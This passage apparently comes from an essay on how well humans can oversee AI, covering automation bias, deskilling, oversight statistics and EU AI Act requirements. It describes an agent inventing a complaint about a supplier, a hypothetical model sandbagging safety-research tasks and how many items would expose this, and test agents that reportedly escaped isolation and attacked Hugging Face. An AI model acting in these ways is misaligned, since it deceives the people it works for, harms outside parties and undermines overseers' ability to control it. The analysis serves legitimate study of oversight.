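| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the AI | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Fewer studies failed with human approval in both rows, but each figure comes from only 20 studies. Across both rows, 13 of 40 studies failed with human approval and 21 of 40 without it. If approval made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

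In one case, the AI tried to estimate how a health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation. The estimate was valid only if people who joined the scheme and people who did not had been following similar trends beforehand. A statistical test showed that they had not. Early drafts played this down, and the researcher refused to publish.

Zhu and colleagues counted such refusals as successes. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep false claims out of journals, but a researcher who rejected every study would have had a failure rate of zero. The method was not credible in 35% of the supervised studies, so people were partly blocking bad research rather than improving it.

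Average accuracy can therefore be the wrong way to judge an overseer. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 treatment recommendations, and ten of them would kill the patient. A reviewer catches five of the ten but also wrongly rejects 3% of the good recommendations, so about 300 patients have an unnecessary extra test. She lowers accuracy from 99.9% to about 97%. In an experiment that counted only right answers, she would look worse than no reviewer, even though she saved five lives. Whether a system should defer to her depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in the off-switch game.

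People often have difficulty noticing when an AI is wrong. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestions were right, and fell to between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experienced radiologists were also misled, though less. In another study, recruiters who were given a better AI were less careful when reading applications and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

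So an overseer may be least alert when the system is most reliable. A hospital could ask her to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's. It could also test her with deliberate errors, as airports test screeners by adding pictures of weapons to scans of passengers' bags.

### Failures that overseers miss

Overseers may also miss failures that anyone could have understood. For example, an AI agent that orders food for a school could invent a complaint about a supplier and post it on a review website, and the school might only find out two months later.

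The delay happened because the staff didn't look at what the agent had done. A capability gap would not explain it, since a child could see that inventing a complaint was wrong. Better explanations from the AI would not have helped, but a rule requiring someone to approve every message to an outside website probably would have.

Poor work can be harder to notice than a forbidden action. Suppose a model completes 10% of the items in coding tasks that researchers present as safety research, but 16% in equivalent tasks that they present as research on making AI more capable.

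Any one of the model's failures could be an honest failure at a hard task, so the pattern shows up only in a comparison of many similar tasks. A researcher would need about 490 independent items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the usual level of statistical significance. She would also need to suspect that the purpose of the research mattered. But she wouldn't need to be able to do the tasks herself if she could tell whether they had been done, so less able overseers could catch a more able system this way.

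People can sometimes stop a system before they understand what it is doing. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test set up their own message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

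Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. This figure probably makes oversight look worse than it is, because a system that people stop in time may do no harm and never enter the records. In cases involving AI agents where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out.

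### Overseers who lose practice

Using an AI may also make people worse at overseeing it. A radiologist learns to spot tumours by reading scans, and if the AI reads them for her, she gets less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions stop reading what they are approving. Some programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

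The best-known evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Margondai and colleagues point out that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the doctors had lost skill, but it is a reason to run a better study.

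Research on pilots suggests that those who rely on automation keep most of their manual flying skill but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. These are the abilities an overseer needs most. In schools, by contrast, reviews of dozens of studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematics. Pupils with a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, but someone who hands a whole task to an AI may not have to decide anything.

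*The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece on the World Economic Forum's website, gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose her feel for what a contract has left out. It recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

This would preserve skills that people already have, but it would not help them check work that was always beyond them. Patients oversee surgeons without ever having had a surgeon's skill, but they rely on other surgeons to do so. If AI takes over the tasks that beginners learn from, those independent experts will retire without replacements, and laypeople will have only other AIs to ask.

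### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires builders of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its results, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

The Act's main rule on overseers' competence is Article 26, which requires organisations that use such systems to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets that standard only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For these systems, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

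These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act applies them to particular high-risk uses, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own research may not have to meet them.

The law does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Margondai and colleagues would prefer measurable standards. They cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who reviewed 41 government policies in a 2022 paper and concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight those policies require. He warned that requiring it anyway can make a flawed system look safe.

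Article 14's "stop" button also depends on somebody pressing it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. The man died ten days later. No capability gap kept the riders from stopping the escalator, but doing so was nobody's particular job.

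Assigning the job to a trained person would solve that problem for an escalator. An overseer of a superintelligence would also have to understand its abilities and limits, as Article 14 requires. If nobody could, a strict reading of the law would bar the system from high-risk uses. But the Act asks only for what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a lenient reading could allow the system to be used with an overseer who understood very little of what she was approving.
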